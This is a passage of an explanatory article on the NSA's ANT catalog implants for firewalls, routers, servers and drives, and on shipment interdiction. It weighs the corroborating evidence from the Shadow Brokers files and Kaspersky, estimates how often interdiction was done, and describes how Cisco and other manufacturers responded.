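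JETPLOW was the catalog's only product for Cisco equipment. It altered the firmware of Cisco's PIX and ASA firewalls. Each time the firewall started, JETPLOW changed the operating system and restored a software implant called BANANAGLEE. If BANANAGLEE did not support the version the firewall was running, JETPLOW could install a simpler back door so that the NSA could regain full access later. SOUFFLETROUGH did much the same for Juniper's SSG firewalls. It used System Management Mode to help hide itself, and its back door could also "beacon home".

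FEEDTROUGH, an implant for Juniper's older NetScreen firewalls, checked the firewall's operating system against a list at every start. If the version was on the list, FEEDTROUGH installed BANANAGLEE, another implant called ZESTYLEAK, or both. If not, the firewall started normally, without them. An owner who installed a new version could therefore shut the NSA out by accident until someone updated the list. According to the NSA sheet, FEEDTROUGH was best used with known operating systems.

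The three MONTANA products altered the BIOS of Juniper routers. SCHOOLMONTANA was for the J-series, SIERRAMONTANA for the M-series and STUCCOMONTANA for the T-series. During startup, the altered BIOS changed JUNOS, the router's operating system, in memory and then ran a software implant called VALIDATOR. The implant survived even if the owner replaced the memory card that held JUNOS. The copy of JUNOS on the card could have been genuine, since the changes happened in memory.

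HEADWATER, an implant for Huawei routers, is the clearest example of one that didn't require intercepting a shipment. Staff at the Remote Operations Center sent it to the router over the internet and used an upgrade command to write it to the startup firmware. After the router restarted, the implant could capture and examine all the internet traffic passing through it. HEADWATER was part of TURBOPANDA, a joint NSA and CIA effort against Huawei equipment.

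### Prices and readiness

The table lists the main products other than GODSURGE, with details from the NSA sheets. ANT priced some hardware in lots of 50, and for these products the table gives the unit cost. COTTONMOUTH-I, for example, cost $1,015,000 for 50, or $20,300 each.

| Product | Device attacked | Type | Installation route on the sheet | Status in 2008 | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
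| DEITYBOUNCE | Dell PowerEdge servers | Firmware | Remote access or interdiction | Deployed | $0 |
| IRONCHEF | HP ProLiant DL380 G5 server | Firmware and hardware | Interdiction | Ready for delivery | $0 |
| GINSU | Desktop PCs with a PCI connector | Software and hardware | Interdiction | Deployed | $0 |
| IRATEMONK | Hard drives from four makers | Firmware | Remote access or interdiction | Deployed | $0 |
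| SWAP | Computers with any of four types of operating system | Firmware and hidden disk area | Remote access or interdiction | Deployed | $0 |
| WISTFULTOLL | Windows computers | Software | Remote access or interdiction | Deployed | $0 |
| COTTONMOUTH-I | Computers, through a USB plug | Hardware | None given | Due January 2009 | $20,300 |
| COTTONMOUTH-II | Computers, through a USB socket | Hardware | None given | Due September 2008 | $4,000 |
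| COTTONMOUTH-III | Computers, through a network and USB socket | Hardware | None given | Due May 2009 | $24,960 |
| FIREWALK | Ethernet networks, through a network and USB socket | Hardware | None given | Prototype | $10,740 |
| JETPLOW | Cisco PIX and ASA firewalls | Firmware | Remote, if BANANAGLEE is present | Widely deployed | $0 |
| SOUFFLETROUGH | Juniper SSG firewalls | Firmware | Remote, if BANANAGLEE is present | Deployed | $0 |
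| FEEDTROUGH | Juniper NetScreen firewalls | Firmware | None given | Deployed on many targets | Not given |
| HALLUXWATER | Huawei Eudemon firewalls | Firmware | None given | Deployed | Not given |
| HEADWATER | Huawei routers | Firmware | Remote | Ready for deployment | Not given |
| SCHOOLMONTANA | Juniper J-series routers | Firmware | None given | Ready for deployment | Not given |

A price of $0 makes sense for software, which costs nothing to copy, although one software implant, SOMBERKNAVE, was priced at $50,000. IRONCHEF and GINSU were also listed at $0 but each needed a hardware part, so the price probably covered only the software.

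The hardware prices are also difficult to compare. TRINITY cost $6,250 when ordered in hundreds, and a HOWLERMONKEY radio cost $750 in an order of 40, so together they account for about a third of the price of a COTTONMOUTH-I. But COTTONMOUTH-II, which used the same digital hardware as COTTONMOUTH-I, cost only $4,000, less than TRINITY alone. According to its sheet, it needed "further integration" before deployment, so the price may have left out some of the parts. The figures, including those for lots of 50, are best read as prices ANT quoted to colleagues rather than records of orders.

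ANT listed most of its firmware tools for servers, disks and firewalls as deployed by mid-2008, while its most elaborate hardware implants, COTTONMOUTH and FIREWALK, were not yet available or were still prototypes. The radios hidden in sockets attracted a lot of attention when the catalog came out, but judging by the catalog's sheets, the NSA was then relying more on altered firmware.

### Which products depended on interdiction

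Seven of the 49 sheets mention interdiction. It is the only installation route given for IRONCHEF, GINSU and GODSURGE, which each needed someone to fit a hardware part. The NSA could install the other four, DEITYBOUNCE, IRATEMONK, SWAP and WISTFULTOLL, through "remote access or interdiction" because they were software or firmware that could be sent over a network.

Even these seven may not all refer to intercepted deliveries. In *IRONCHEF*, Schneier (2014) presumed that "through interdiction" meant intercepting a computer in transit, which is the natural reading for a server that needed a new circuit fitted. That reading fits WISTFULTOLL less well. WISTFULTOLL collected information about a Windows computer, and in an interdiction an operator could run it from a USB stick and take the results away on the same stick, but there is usually little to learn from a computer that has just left the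 factory. The catalog may therefore use "interdiction" for any occasion when someone briefly got hold of a target's machine, such as while it was in luggage or away for repair. If so, the word on the DEITYBOUNCE or SWAP sheet does not necessarily refer to an intercepted delivery either.

The other 42 sheets do not mention interdiction, and for many of them it would have been irrelevant. Fifteen concern mobile phones and phone networks. One of these describes TYPHON HX, a portable base station that imitated a phone company's equipment and cost $175,800 according to The Register's *How the NSA hacks PCs, phones, routers, hard disks* (2013). Other sheets describe radar units and Wi-Fi attack tools that NSA staff operated themselves. But the omission doesn't rule out interdiction. Someone had to fit a FIREWALK socket into the equipment, and a workshop along the delivery route would have been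 a convenient place for that. A COTTONMOUTH-I plug needed less effort, since a visitor could have swapped a cable or keyboard in an office.

All seven products linked to interdiction were for computers or their disks, and none of the nine router and firewall sheets mentions it. This doesn't fit well with the June 2010 memo, which lists routers among the intercepted goods and describes devices for Syria's internet backbone. However, the catalog is about two years older than the memo, and its 49 sheets may not cover everything ANT offered, so TAO could have used a tool that the public has never seen.

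The Cisco box in the memo's photograph can't be matched to an implant in the catalog either. JETPLOW is the only candidate, but its catalog sheet mentions neither interdiction nor a beacon. According to the sheet, the NSA could install JETPLOW remotely if BANANAGLEE was already on the firewall. *NSA's TAO Division Codewords*, a glossary on the Electrospaces weblog, likewise describes BANANAGLEE as a non-persistent implant that made this possible. Neither source explains how BANANAGLEE got onto the firewall. Staff could conceivably have loaded both at a workshop, but JETPLOW worked only on firewalls, and the memo does not identify the product in the box. The catalog shows that the NSA could alter some Cisco firewalls, and the photograph shows that it opened at least one Cisco package, but neither document connects the two.

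## How well is the record corroborated, and how often was it done?

The memo, the 2013 slide and the catalog are all internal NSA papers. The memo's author was celebrating a success, and ANT's developers were describing what their tools were supposed to do, so outside evidence matters. Most of it comes from hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and malware that the Russian security company Kaspersky found on victims' computers and described in 2015. Both are good evidence that the NSA had tools like those in the catalog, but much weaker evidence that it intercepted shipments.

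### The Shadow Brokers' files

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of what they called NSA cyber weapons, and as proof gave away about 250 megabytes of tools for attacking firewalls. The researcher Mustafa Al-Bassam listed the tools in *Equation Group Firewall Operations Catalogue* (2016) and marked five names that also appear in the ANT catalog: BANANAGLEE, JETPLOW, FEEDTROUGH, ZESTYLEAK and TURBOPANDA.

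The names alone are weak evidence, because the catalog had been public for more than two years and a forger could have copied them. The Intercept's *The NSA Was Hacked, Snowden Documents Confirm* (2016) reported a stronger match. A previously unpublished draft NSA manual in Snowden's archive contains an instruction to use a particular 16-character string with SECONDDATE, a tool that redirects a target's browser to an NSA server. The same string appears in 14 of the leaked files, and a forger working from published documents could not have known it.

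The string directly authenticates only SECONDDATE. But Al-Bassam lists SECONDDATE as a module for BANANAGLEE, the implant that the catalog's JETPLOW was meant to restore on Cisco firewalls, which links the string to the catalog indirectly.

The match also supports the Snowden archive, the source of the June 2010 memo. According to The Intercept, an NSA presentation from April 2013 describes successful SECONDDATE attacks on Pakistan's National Telecommunications Corporation and a Lebanese internet provider. The presentation seems to belong to the same programme review as the slide about the intercepted telephone equipment. The slide is harder to dismiss because at least one tool in that review was real. However, this doesn't test the slide's account of the interception.

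The manufacturers could examine the code for themselves. Cisco's *Shadow Brokers* (2016) identified three items aimed at its firewalls. EXTRABACON exploited a flaw that was new to Cisco, EPICBANANA exploited one that the company had fixed in 2011, and JETPLOW was a persistent implant. (Cisco described JETPLOW as an implant of EPICBANANA, whereas the catalog and Al-Bassam both connect it with BANANAGLEE.)

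These exploits suggest how BANANAGLEE first got onto a firewall, which the catalog does not explain. EXTRABACON could give an attacker full control of a firewall through SNMP, a protocol for monitoring network equipment, but the attacker had to know the firewall's SNMP password and send the traffic from an approved address. EPICBANANA required a login password. A hacker already inside the target's network might have met these conditions, loaded BANANAGLEE into the firewall's memory and then used it to install JETPLOW, none of which required physical access to the firewall.

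The Juniper code is a little more suggestive. In *Shadow Brokers Release of Hacking Code*, written for Juniper, dscholl (2016) reported that the files contained an attack on the company's NetScreen firewalls that required either administrator privileges or physical access. Staff at a load station would have had physical access, and a new firewall normally still has its factory password. But a hacker who had stolen the administrator's password could have carried out the attack remotely.

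All five matching names refer to software or firmware for firewalls. Al-Bassam's list includes none of the catalog's hardware implants, and nothing in it concerns a shipment.

### Altered hard drives

Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015) describes a group of hackers that had been active since at least 2001. Kaspersky did not name the NSA, but it recovered two versions, with compilation dates in 2010 and 2013, of a module that rewrites hard drive firmware. The older version worked on drives from Maxtor, Seagate, Western Digital and Samsung, the same four makes the catalog lists for IRATEMONK. The newer version added others, including Toshiba and Micron.

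Other details point to the NSA. The malware contained the name GROK, which Kaspersky had seen in documents published by Der Spiegel. It also contained the letters "UR" in connection with an installer. They may stand for UNITEDRAKE, one of the two NSA programs that could load IRATEMONK. Schneier on Security's *The Equation Group's Sophisticated Hacking and Exploitation Tools* (2015) quotes a Reuters report in which a former intelligence operative confirmed that the NSA had developed a way to hide spyware in hard drives, but did not know which operations had used it.

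This is stronger evidence than the Shadow Brokers' files in one respect, because Kaspersky found signs that the attackers had used the module on real targets. Kaspersky identified only "a few victims" and concluded that the attackers probably reserved the module for the most valuable ones or for very unusual circumstances.

However, the module was an add-on for two general Windows spying programs. It rewrote the drive from inside a computer the attackers had already infected, so nobody had to intercept the drive. The finding supports the "remote access" part of the catalog's phrase "remote access or interdiction".

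### Discs that arrived by post

Of all the outside evidence, Kaspersky's other finding comes closest to showing interception itself. After a scientific conference in Houston in 2009, some participants received a CD of conference material in the post. When a participant put it into a computer, a program on the disc tried to exploit three Windows flaws to gain administrator rights, showed a slideshow of photographs from the event and installed an implant that Kaspersky called DoubleFantasy. DoubleFantasy gathered basic information so that the attackers could decide whether the victim was worth pursuing.

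Securelist's *Equation Group*, a technical analysis on Kaspersky's research site, shows that the disc was carefully prepared. Microsoft did not yet know about two of the three flaws. The program did not install the implant if it detected certain security products or if the date was after 1 July 2010. The program was compiled on 23 December 2009, probably specifically for this disc, but the implant was several months older.

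Kaspersky took the discs as a sign of interdiction, in this case a swap in the post. It did not believe the organisers were responsible, but it did not know how the attackers had infected the discs. They could have hacked the organisers' computers and altered the files before anyone made the discs, or interfered at the company that copied them. In either case, the infected discs would have gone through the post untouched. Kaspersky does not mention a clean disc from the same mailing, which would have been better evidence of a swap.

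Kaspersky's second example was an Oracle installation disc that contained an implant from around 2001 to 2004. The company gives even less detail about how that disc reached its victim.

Swapping the discs, if the attackers did swap them, would have been much easier than opening a server and rewriting its firmware, because a replacement disc needs only a convincing label and packaging. But the Houston case fits the NSA's account of when interdiction was worthwhile. Securelist called it "a rare and unusual operation" and presumed that the attackers wanted important victims whom they could not reach in other ways, such as through the web.

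### Tools that outsiders rebuilt

Some researchers have tested whether the catalog's designs were possible by building their own. Two contributors to the NSA Playset project reproduced the attack on Dell servers through the JTAG debugging connection. Their presentation, *NSA Playset*, introduced SOLDERPEEK, a circuit board that does the job of FLUXBABBITT, and SAVIORBURST, firmware that corresponds to GODSURGE. They set out to demonstrate a persistent compromise and to release everything others would need to adapt the attack to different equipment with a JTAG connection. Both had about ten years' experience with chip debugging and security, so the work took specialist skill but not the resources of a government.

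Other Playset devices include a radio hidden in a USB cable, similar to COTTONMOUTH-I, and a PCI implant that can read a computer's memory.

Outsiders tried to reproduce JETPLOW before they could see the original, which makes it a rarer kind of test. *JETPLOW is dead. Long live the JETPLOW!* (Bazhin, 2017) describes an independent attempt to replicate the implant and compares the results with the code that the Shadow Brokers later published.

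These projects remove one reason to doubt the catalog, which is that its tools might have been unrealistic. They are not evidence that the NSA used any of the tools, let alone installed them in transit.

### What the published totals count

The NSA could say how often it intercepted shipments, but in its replies to Der Spiegel in 2013 and The Intercept in 2014 it described its work only in general terms, without confirming or denying that it opened parcels. In 2016, the agency did not respond when The Intercept asked about the Shadow Brokers, the Snowden documents and NSA malware.

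Der Spiegel's totals for TAO, 258 targets in 89 countries and 279 operations in 2010, don't translate into a number of devices. A target might be one person or a telephone company with thousands of machines. The totals also cover every method TAO used, so an operation might involve no hardware.

No published document gives the share of implants that came from interdiction, so the implant totals don't show how often it was done either. If interdiction accounted for 1% of the 85,000 infiltrated computers in the US budget projection, that would be 850 devices, and at 0.1% it would be 85. The Intercept also cites an NSA document that put the number of computers in the agency's infection and monitoring system in the millions. This is so much larger than the budget figure that it may describe the system's planned capacity.

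Kaspersky counted more than 500 Equation Group victims. Because the malware could delete itself, the company assumed tens of thousands of infections had occurred over the years. It also found what looked like serial numbers in the malware. If these rose by one with each infection, they would imply about 2,000 infections a month in 2008. These estimates cover infections by any route, including websites and USB sticks.

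The catalog's remarks about individual products also reveal little about how often the NSA intercepted shipments. JETPLOW was "widely deployed", according to the sheet reproduced in Schneier on Security's *JETPLOW* (2014), but the NSA could install it remotely, without intercepting a shipment. IRONCHEF depended on interdiction but may not have been in use.

The documented minimum is therefore two interceptions, the Syrian one and the one in 2013. The true number is very likely higher. The memo's author wrote of shipments to targets "throughout the world" and ranked these operations among TAO's most productive, which would be unlikely if there had been only one or two. But The Intercept concluded in its 2019 review that supply chain attacks seemed to be rare compared with deceptive emails and malware sent over the internet. This evidence is consistent with anything from a few dozen altered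 devices to many hundreds.

### Why nobody has produced an altered device

As far as is publicly known, nobody has recovered a device that the NSA altered in one of these operations. How strongly this suggests that the NSA rarely intercepted shipments depends on how likely a buyer was to find an implant and make it public.

If each altered device had a one-in-ten chance of being found and publicised, independently of the others, the chance that 20 devices all stayed hidden would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In general, if each of *n* devices independently has a chance *p* of becoming public, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the result for several values, which are illustrations and not estimates of the real chance.

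| Chance that each device becomes public | All of 20 stay hidden | All of 100 stay hidden | All of 1,000 stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | Below 0.1% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Below 0.1% |
| 10% | 12% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| 20% | 1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

How surprising it is that no altered device has been recovered depends heavily on the chance of discovering each one. If that chance were 20%, the absence would be surprising even if the NSA had altered only 20 devices. If it were 1%, the absence would be unremarkable for 20 devices and still quite possible for 100.

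The chance that any one altered device would become public was probably low, because someone had to find the implant and then decide to talk about it. If each of those steps had a one-in-five chance, the combined chance would be 4%.

Implants were hard to find. According to a secret 2009 US intelligence estimate quoted by The Intercept, the agencies themselves lacked the access and technology to detect supply chain operations reliably. Most buyers would have been worse equipped. Manufacturers had trouble too. At a press roundtable reported on MacSurfer, a reporter asked John Stewart, Cisco's security chief, whether the company had ever identified strange hardware in its products. "No, we couldn't," he replied. According to SecurityWeek's *Juniper Confirms Leaked Implants Target Its Products*, Juniper said it had investigated thousands of systems after the December 2013 disclosures and found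 no evidence of a compromise. This is evidence against very widespread tampering with Juniper equipment, but weaker evidence against tampering aimed at a small number of foreign targets, whose equipment may not have been among the systems Juniper examined.

A buyer who did find an implant might also have kept quiet. The 2009 estimate says that victims and investigators were often unwilling to report incidents. A government might not want to admit that a foreign agency had been inside its telephone network, or might leave the implant running and feed it false information. US agencies kept quiet too. An internal wiki page from 2012 appears to refer to Chinese and Russian BIOS malware they had found, and the public learned of it only because Snowden leaked the page.

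Kaspersky's figures give a rough idea of how many infections can go undetected. The company counted about 500 Equation Group victims, which is at most a few per cent of the total if there really were tens of thousands of infections. It counted them after it had learned what to look for, and most of the malware ran in Windows, where security software can search for it. An implant in a server's firmware would have been harder to find.

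Outsiders sometimes find altered network equipment. The security company FireEye reported 14 Cisco routers with altered firmware in Ukraine, the Philippines, Mexico and India, according to Schneier on Security. The report does not connect the routers with interdiction, but it shows that tampering could be discovered even though, as FireEye noted, very few owners monitor their routers for it.

Trammell Hudson, a security researcher who had helped discover flaws in the firmware of Apple's MacBooks, told The Intercept he was surprised that so few firmware attacks had come to light. He thought that either the industry was bad at detecting them or attackers used such implants only in very selective operations. Both could be true, and the lack of recovered devices is consistent with either explanation.

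The calculation also treats the discovery of each device as independent of the others, which is probably wrong. If many devices carried the same well-hidden implant, they would tend to stay hidden together. For the same average chance of discovery, a long period without a discovery would then be more likely than the table shows.

The lack of any publicly reported discovery of an altered device still puts a loose limit on the scale. If each device independently had about a 1% chance of being found and publicly reported, the NSA could have altered about 300 before the chance of no reports fell to 5%. At 0.1%, the figure would be about 3,000. The lack of reports is therefore no reason to doubt the two documented operations, and it fits a programme that altered dozens or even hundreds of devices. It is harder to reconcile with a programme that altered many thousands, unless the implants were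 almost impossible to find or the people who found them nearly always kept quiet.

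## How did Cisco and other manufacturers respond?

When Der Spiegel published its articles on TAO, the manufacturers had no altered device to examine, so at first they could speak only about their own conduct, and most denied helping the NSA. In May 2014, after the photograph of its box became public, Cisco asked the US government not to interfere with its deliveries. By 2015 it was sending some orders to addresses unconnected to the customer.

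### The first denials

Der Spiegel had found no sign that the companies had helped with the tools or known about them, but Appelbaum named them in Hamburg. He hoped that naming them would make them say whether they were accomplices or victims, according to iTnews' *Server vendors named in NSA spying toolkit*. The Desk's *American companies respond to new NSA hacking claims* (2014) collected many of the answers, and Burt's *Cisco, Dell, Others Push Back at NSA Spying* (2014) reported others.

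| Company | On helping the NSA | On knowing about the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Had never worked with the NSA on a backdoor | Unaware of the programme |
| Cisco | Does not work with any government to weaken its products | Unaware of JETPLOW until the catalog came out |
| Dell | Does not work with any government to compromise its products | No direct answer |
| HP | Does not knowingly build in vulnerabilities | No reason to think anyone had compromised the server in the catalog |
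| Huawei | No direct answer | No knowledge of any modifications; opened an investigation |
| Juniper | Had not helped anyone create BIOS implants | Unaware of any |
| Microsoft | Gives no government "direct or unfettered access" to customers' data | Not familiar with ARKSTREAM |
| Western Digital | Had not taken part | No knowledge of implants for its drives |
| Seagate, Oracle | Declined to comment | Declined to comment |

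Some of these answers were narrower than they looked. Microsoft's did not rule out indirect or limited access, and it concerned customers' data, whereas the catalog was about taking over their computers. Dell's first answer was narrower still. Dell told Appelbaum, Horchert and Stöcker (2014), in *Shopping for Spy Gear*, that it complied with the laws of every country where it operated, which a company obeying a secret government order could also have said. Within days, Dell's security chief, John McClurg, issued the fuller denial in the table and added that it covered software implants and backdoors "for any purpose whatsoever".

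Huawei, by contrast, first acknowledged a possible problem and then denied it. Its *Security Notice-Statement About the Networking Equipment Infiltration Article in Der Spiegel* (2013), published on 30 December, acknowledged a "potential weakness planted in some Huawei products" and announced a detailed investigation. In January, its finance chief, Cathy Meng, called the report groundless and said there had been no network incidents caused by security problems, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Huawei Denies US Spies Compromised its Equipment*. The absence of incidents is weak evidence against a hidden implant, since a good one copies traffic without disturbing the network.

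Cisco's security response team said that Der Spiegel's article had not disclosed any vulnerabilities in Cisco products. Randy Bush, writing on a mailing list for network engineers, called this disingenuous and quoted the catalog's description of JETPLOW. Weimer (2013), in *NSA able to compromise Cisco, Juniper, Huawei switches*, took Cisco's side, arguing that a telephone does not necessarily have a vulnerability just because someone plants a bug in it. Weimer's distinction is reasonable, but it means that Cisco's usual promise to fix vulnerabilities could do little for a customer whose equipment the NSA had opened, because there may be no flaw to fix.

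John Stewart, Cisco's security chief, replied to readers' comments below the company's first statement. He wrote that Cisco was under no secret US orders and, as far as he knew, had been under none in his 11 years there. One reader, Dave Clemente, cited a *New York Times* report that employees who handle secret surveillance orders may not be allowed to discuss them even with colleagues. If so, an executive could honestly deny that his company was under such orders and still be wrong. Stewart told another reader that nobody can prove a negative, and said that Cisco was open to more outside inspection of its products.

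The denials also barely addressed the interception of shipments. Cisco's December statement was about weakened products and backdoors, and didn't mention shipping. A company could truthfully deny weakening its products and still tell a government who had bought them. Stewart's remark about secret orders would rule out that Cisco was forced to hand over sales records, but it could still have shared them voluntarily. There is no evidence that it did, and the 2013 operation shows that the NSA had other ways to trace an order.

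### Cisco asks for rules

The photograph made shipping the main issue. The Guardian published an excerpt from Greenwald's book on Monday 12 May 2014. Cisco's general counsel, Mark Chandler, replied the next day on behalf of the company's leadership in *Internet Security Necessary for Global Technology Economy*. He repeated that Cisco did not work with any government to weaken its products. He also argued that because Cisco obeyed US laws restricting exports to certain customers and destinations, it "ought to be able to count on the government" not to interfere with the exports those laws allowed.

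Chandler endorsed three principles from IBM's general counsel, Bob Weber, who wanted governments to reject rules that force companies to store data locally, to leave commercial encryption alone, and, in the US case, to hold a proper debate on surveillance. Cisco added its own proposals:

- Governments should promptly report the flaws they find to the manufacturer, unless a court finds a compelling reason for a temporary delay. They should not stop anyone else from reporting flaws.
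- Governments should not interfere with companies' lawful delivery of internet equipment "as ordered by their customers".
- Clear standards should protect customers' information when a US company's subsidiary holds it outside the United States.

The rule on deliveries was the strictest of these. Cisco accepted that a court might let a government keep a flaw secret for a time, but it proposed no such exception for opening a parcel. The rule covered only "lawful" deliveries, so it would not have protected equipment exported in breach of sanctions. It would have barred the NSA from altering a legal shipment even if everyone agreed that the target was dangerous.

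Chandler warned that without such rules, customers would look for suppliers they believed, "rightly or wrongly", were out of governments' reach. He also thought the disclosures were helping governments that wanted tighter state control of the internet.

Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, took the request to President Obama in a letter dated 15 May. The Financial Times reported it first, and *In Letter to Obama, Cisco CEO Complains About NSA Allegations* (Hesseldahl, 2014), on the technology news site Re/code, included the full text. "We simply cannot operate this way," Chambers wrote. He said that Cisco shipped its products from both inside and outside the United States and that, "if these allegations are true", interception would undermine confidence in the whole industry's ability to deliver its products.

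Chambers proposed a less specific remedy than Chandler did. *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance as a matter of 'trust'* (Scuiletti, 2014) quotes his request for "standards of conduct" with safeguards and limits that would serve both national security and global commerce. That wording would allow some interceptions, provided the government had rules for them. According to Silicon UK's *Cisco’s Chambers Writes To Obama Over NSA Spying*, he also wanted reforms that countries worldwide would honour, and warned that US technological leadership would suffer unless the president led a new approach.

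He explained the international part to reporters at a conference in San Francisco the following Tuesday. He said countries should agree that "we won't mess with the supply chain", and he hoped Obama would take the lead. Such an agreement would have been harder to achieve than a US rule, because other governments would have had to make the same promise and there would have had to be some way of checking that they kept it. But with a US rule alone, buyers could not have known that their routers were safe from everyone else. Network Computing's *NSA Reports Prompt Chambers To Ask Obama For Changes* reported that Chambers, when asked about the photograph, said it "could very likely have been a training exercise". The caption refers to intercepted packages, and nothing in it supports that idea.

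Many commenters on Chandler's post did not believe him. Two pointed out that slides leaked by Snowden named Cisco as an NSA partner. One of them asked Cisco to explain the partnership, but acknowledged that the interceptions counted in the company's favour, since the NSA would hardly need to open boxes if Cisco were weakening the equipment for it. Another commenter thought the NSA would not want Cisco's help with a backdoor, because hundreds of employees would learn of it and many would soon leave for other jobs. These are good reasons to believe Cisco did not build the implants, but they don't establish what else a partnership might have involved.

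Another reader asked why Cisco had not found implants in equipment that customers sent back for repair. The reader reasoned that some altered devices must have broken down, and that if Cisco missed the implant, it might refurbish the device and sell it to someone else. Cisco did not reply publicly. The risk of reselling a device with a working implant would have been greatest if the implant was in firmware that a routine reinstallation would not overwrite. Whether any altered device was ever returned is unknown, and a government telephone company in Syria may not have been able to return one.

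### The government's reply

The NSA neither confirmed nor denied that it had intercepted Cisco's products. It told The Wall Street Journal that the US government's own use of the same products should reassure other customers, and that it took care not to affect "innocent users". It told The Financial Times that its foreign intelligence collection was not "arbitrary and unconstrained". In another statement quoted by IT World Canada, the agency said it used its technical capabilities only for lawful foreign intelligence operations.

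The government's own purchases are a fair argument against the claim that every Cisco router had a backdoor, because such a backdoor would also expose US agencies. They do not rule out interdiction, because the NSA could open a parcel bound for Damascus without affecting the routers in its own offices, which is much of the method's appeal.

The NSA's promise about innocent users is also hard to reconcile with the Syrian operation, because few of the people whose call records it copied could have been intelligence targets. The agency may have meant only that it did not alter equipment that other customers had bought.

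None of these replies gave Cisco the rule it wanted. Chambers had still received no direct response by March 2015, according to Techdirt's *Cisco Shipping Hardware To Bogus Addresses To Throw Off NSA Intercept-And-Implant Efforts*. The closest thing to an official policy that the NSA cited was Presidential Policy Directive 28, which Obama had issued four months before Chambers wrote to him. The directive requires taking account of global trade, which is a much weaker commitment than leaving lawful deliveries alone.

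### Decoy addresses

Stewart told a conference in Melbourne on 18 March 2015 that, to avoid interception, Cisco would ship equipment for its most worried customers to addresses unconnected to them. The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) reported that these were vacant premises and that Cisco also used false identities. Some customers preferred to drive to a distributor and collect the hardware themselves.

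The reasoning assumes that an agency intercepts only selected shipments. It has a limited number of people who can open a router, alter it and repack it convincingly, so it has to know which parcel to take. If it can't tell where a router is going, Stewart said, "you'd have to target all of them".

If the NSA could intercept 10 of the 1,000 similar parcels in transit in a month, and nothing distinguished the decoy order from the rest, it would have a 1% chance of picking that order. But if a single email or database entry revealed the address, the chance would be close to 100%. The value of a decoy therefore depends almost entirely on how well the buyer and seller keep the address secret.

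Several readers of *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) doubted that the fake addresses would hide the buyers from the NSA. One suggested that the NSA could get into Cisco's customer database and match the decoys to the buyers. Cisco could hardly avoid keeping such records, because it had to know its real customers to comply with the export laws that Chandler had mentioned. Another reader, as a joke, wrote a database query that would list every Cisco delivery to an address missing from a general address register. A badly chosen false address could indeed attract attention.

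A false name on the label would probably not have stopped the analysts in the 2013 operation, who had already hacked the people involved and obtained the packing documents. It could have helped against an agency that knew less, such as one that searched a courier's records for a particular company's name.

Size is another difficulty. A reader called Giuseppe doubted that the NSA would overlook a tonne of networking hardware going to an ordinary address. A single firewall can go to an empty house without much notice, but equipment for a national backbone, which is what STE ordered, probably can't. Someone also has to protect the goods on a second journey, from the decoy address to the buyer.

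One reader predicted that the NSA would just intercept every shipment within 300 miles of the target. The agency could then alter all of them and use the beacons to identify which device had reached the right network. This would work in principle, but it would be expensive and would leave implants in the equipment of many uninvolved buyers, any of whom might find one. Decoys could therefore make interdiction less attractive even if they did not make it impossible.

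Several of Schneier's readers objected that false addresses do nothing about equipment altered before it leaves the factory. Techdirt made a similar point about components that reach Cisco from its own suppliers, and added that the government might treat the false addresses as close to fraud and require Cisco to declare each package's real destination. It considered the practice mostly a public show of annoyance. That seems a little harsh, since a decoy costs little and defeats at least the simplest kind of targeting, but nobody has published evidence that it ever prevented an interception.

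Stewart said that there would always be some risk, even with this measure, and that nothing could guarantee protection against the NSA. According to CIO's *To avoid NSA, Cisco gear gets delivered to strange addresses* (2015), he said that Cisco lost control of a device after handing it to DHL or FedEx, and that a dedicated team with enough patience would probably succeed at least once. He considered the risk low for most customers. Cisco had examined some of its routers for spy chips, but did not know what an NSA implant would look like.

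### Orders from China, Russia and Brazil

Chambers told Obama that interception would damage US sales, and Cisco's orders from several large developing countries had already fallen sharply. The figures below compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. They come from Wolf Street's *NSA Spying Crushes US Tech Companies in Emerging Markets*, TahawulTech and eWeek's *Cisco Continues to Struggle in Emerging Markets*. For the last quarter, eWeek gives one combined figure for Brazil, Russia, India and China.

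| Country | Quarter to July 2013 | Quarter to October 2013 | Quarter to January 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Not given | −30% | −12% for the four countries |
| Brazil | No change | −25% | −12% for the four countries |
| China | −6% | −18% | −12% for the four countries |
| India | +19% | −18% | −12% for the four countries |
| Mexico | Not given | −18% | −10% |

Reports of interdiction could not have caused the largest falls, which came in the quarter that ended on 26 October 2013. That was two months before Der Spiegel first described the practice and more than six months before the photograph appeared. The falls may have been a reaction to news of the NSA's other surveillance, which had been coming out since June. The next quarter included the first four weeks after Der Spiegel's articles, but its combined fall was smaller than the fall in any of the four countries the quarter before.

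In November 2013, Chambers put much of the blame on economic uncertainty and the US government shutdown that October, and gave the spying scandal a smaller role, according to UPI's *Cisco CEO blames NSA and government shutdown for stock decline* (2013). The shutdown explains little of the decline abroad, including in Russia and Brazil, because the business it cost Cisco was with US federal agencies. Kerner's *Cisco Reports First Quarter Fiscal 2014 Earnings* put that loss at about $50 million, or roughly a fifth of the gap between Cisco's revenue of $12.1 billion and the $12.36 billion that analysts had expected.

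A general slowdown in developing economies fits the numbers better. All ten of Cisco's largest emerging markets missed their forecasts, and orders were still falling in the last weeks of the quarter. Buyers in all ten countries might have reacted to the same disclosures, but they could also have been short of money at the same time. Orders from telecommunications companies fell 12% in the January quarter, which suggests that one group of customers was cutting back. This does not separate the explanations either, because those companies had particular reason to worry about the NSA.

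Cisco's business in China was already shrinking in the quarter to July, and Chambers spoke of "challenging political dynamics" there. A committee of the US House of Representatives had called Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, security threats in October 2012. Chinese buyers may have responded by turning to domestic suppliers, even before the first Snowden stories. The falls in orders from India and Brazil are stronger evidence that the disclosures hurt Cisco's sales, since orders there had been growing or steady until the disclosures became a major international story. Brazil was also at the centre of the controversy that autumn.

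The best evidence that spying hurt Cisco's sales is the company's own statement in May 2014 that customers in some developing countries had delayed purchases because of the NSA scandal. Cisco said this the same week the book excerpt appeared, so the photograph can't have caused the earlier delays. Cisco also had an interest in blaming the government for poor results, particularly in a week when it was asking the government for new rules. It did not say how much business it had lost.

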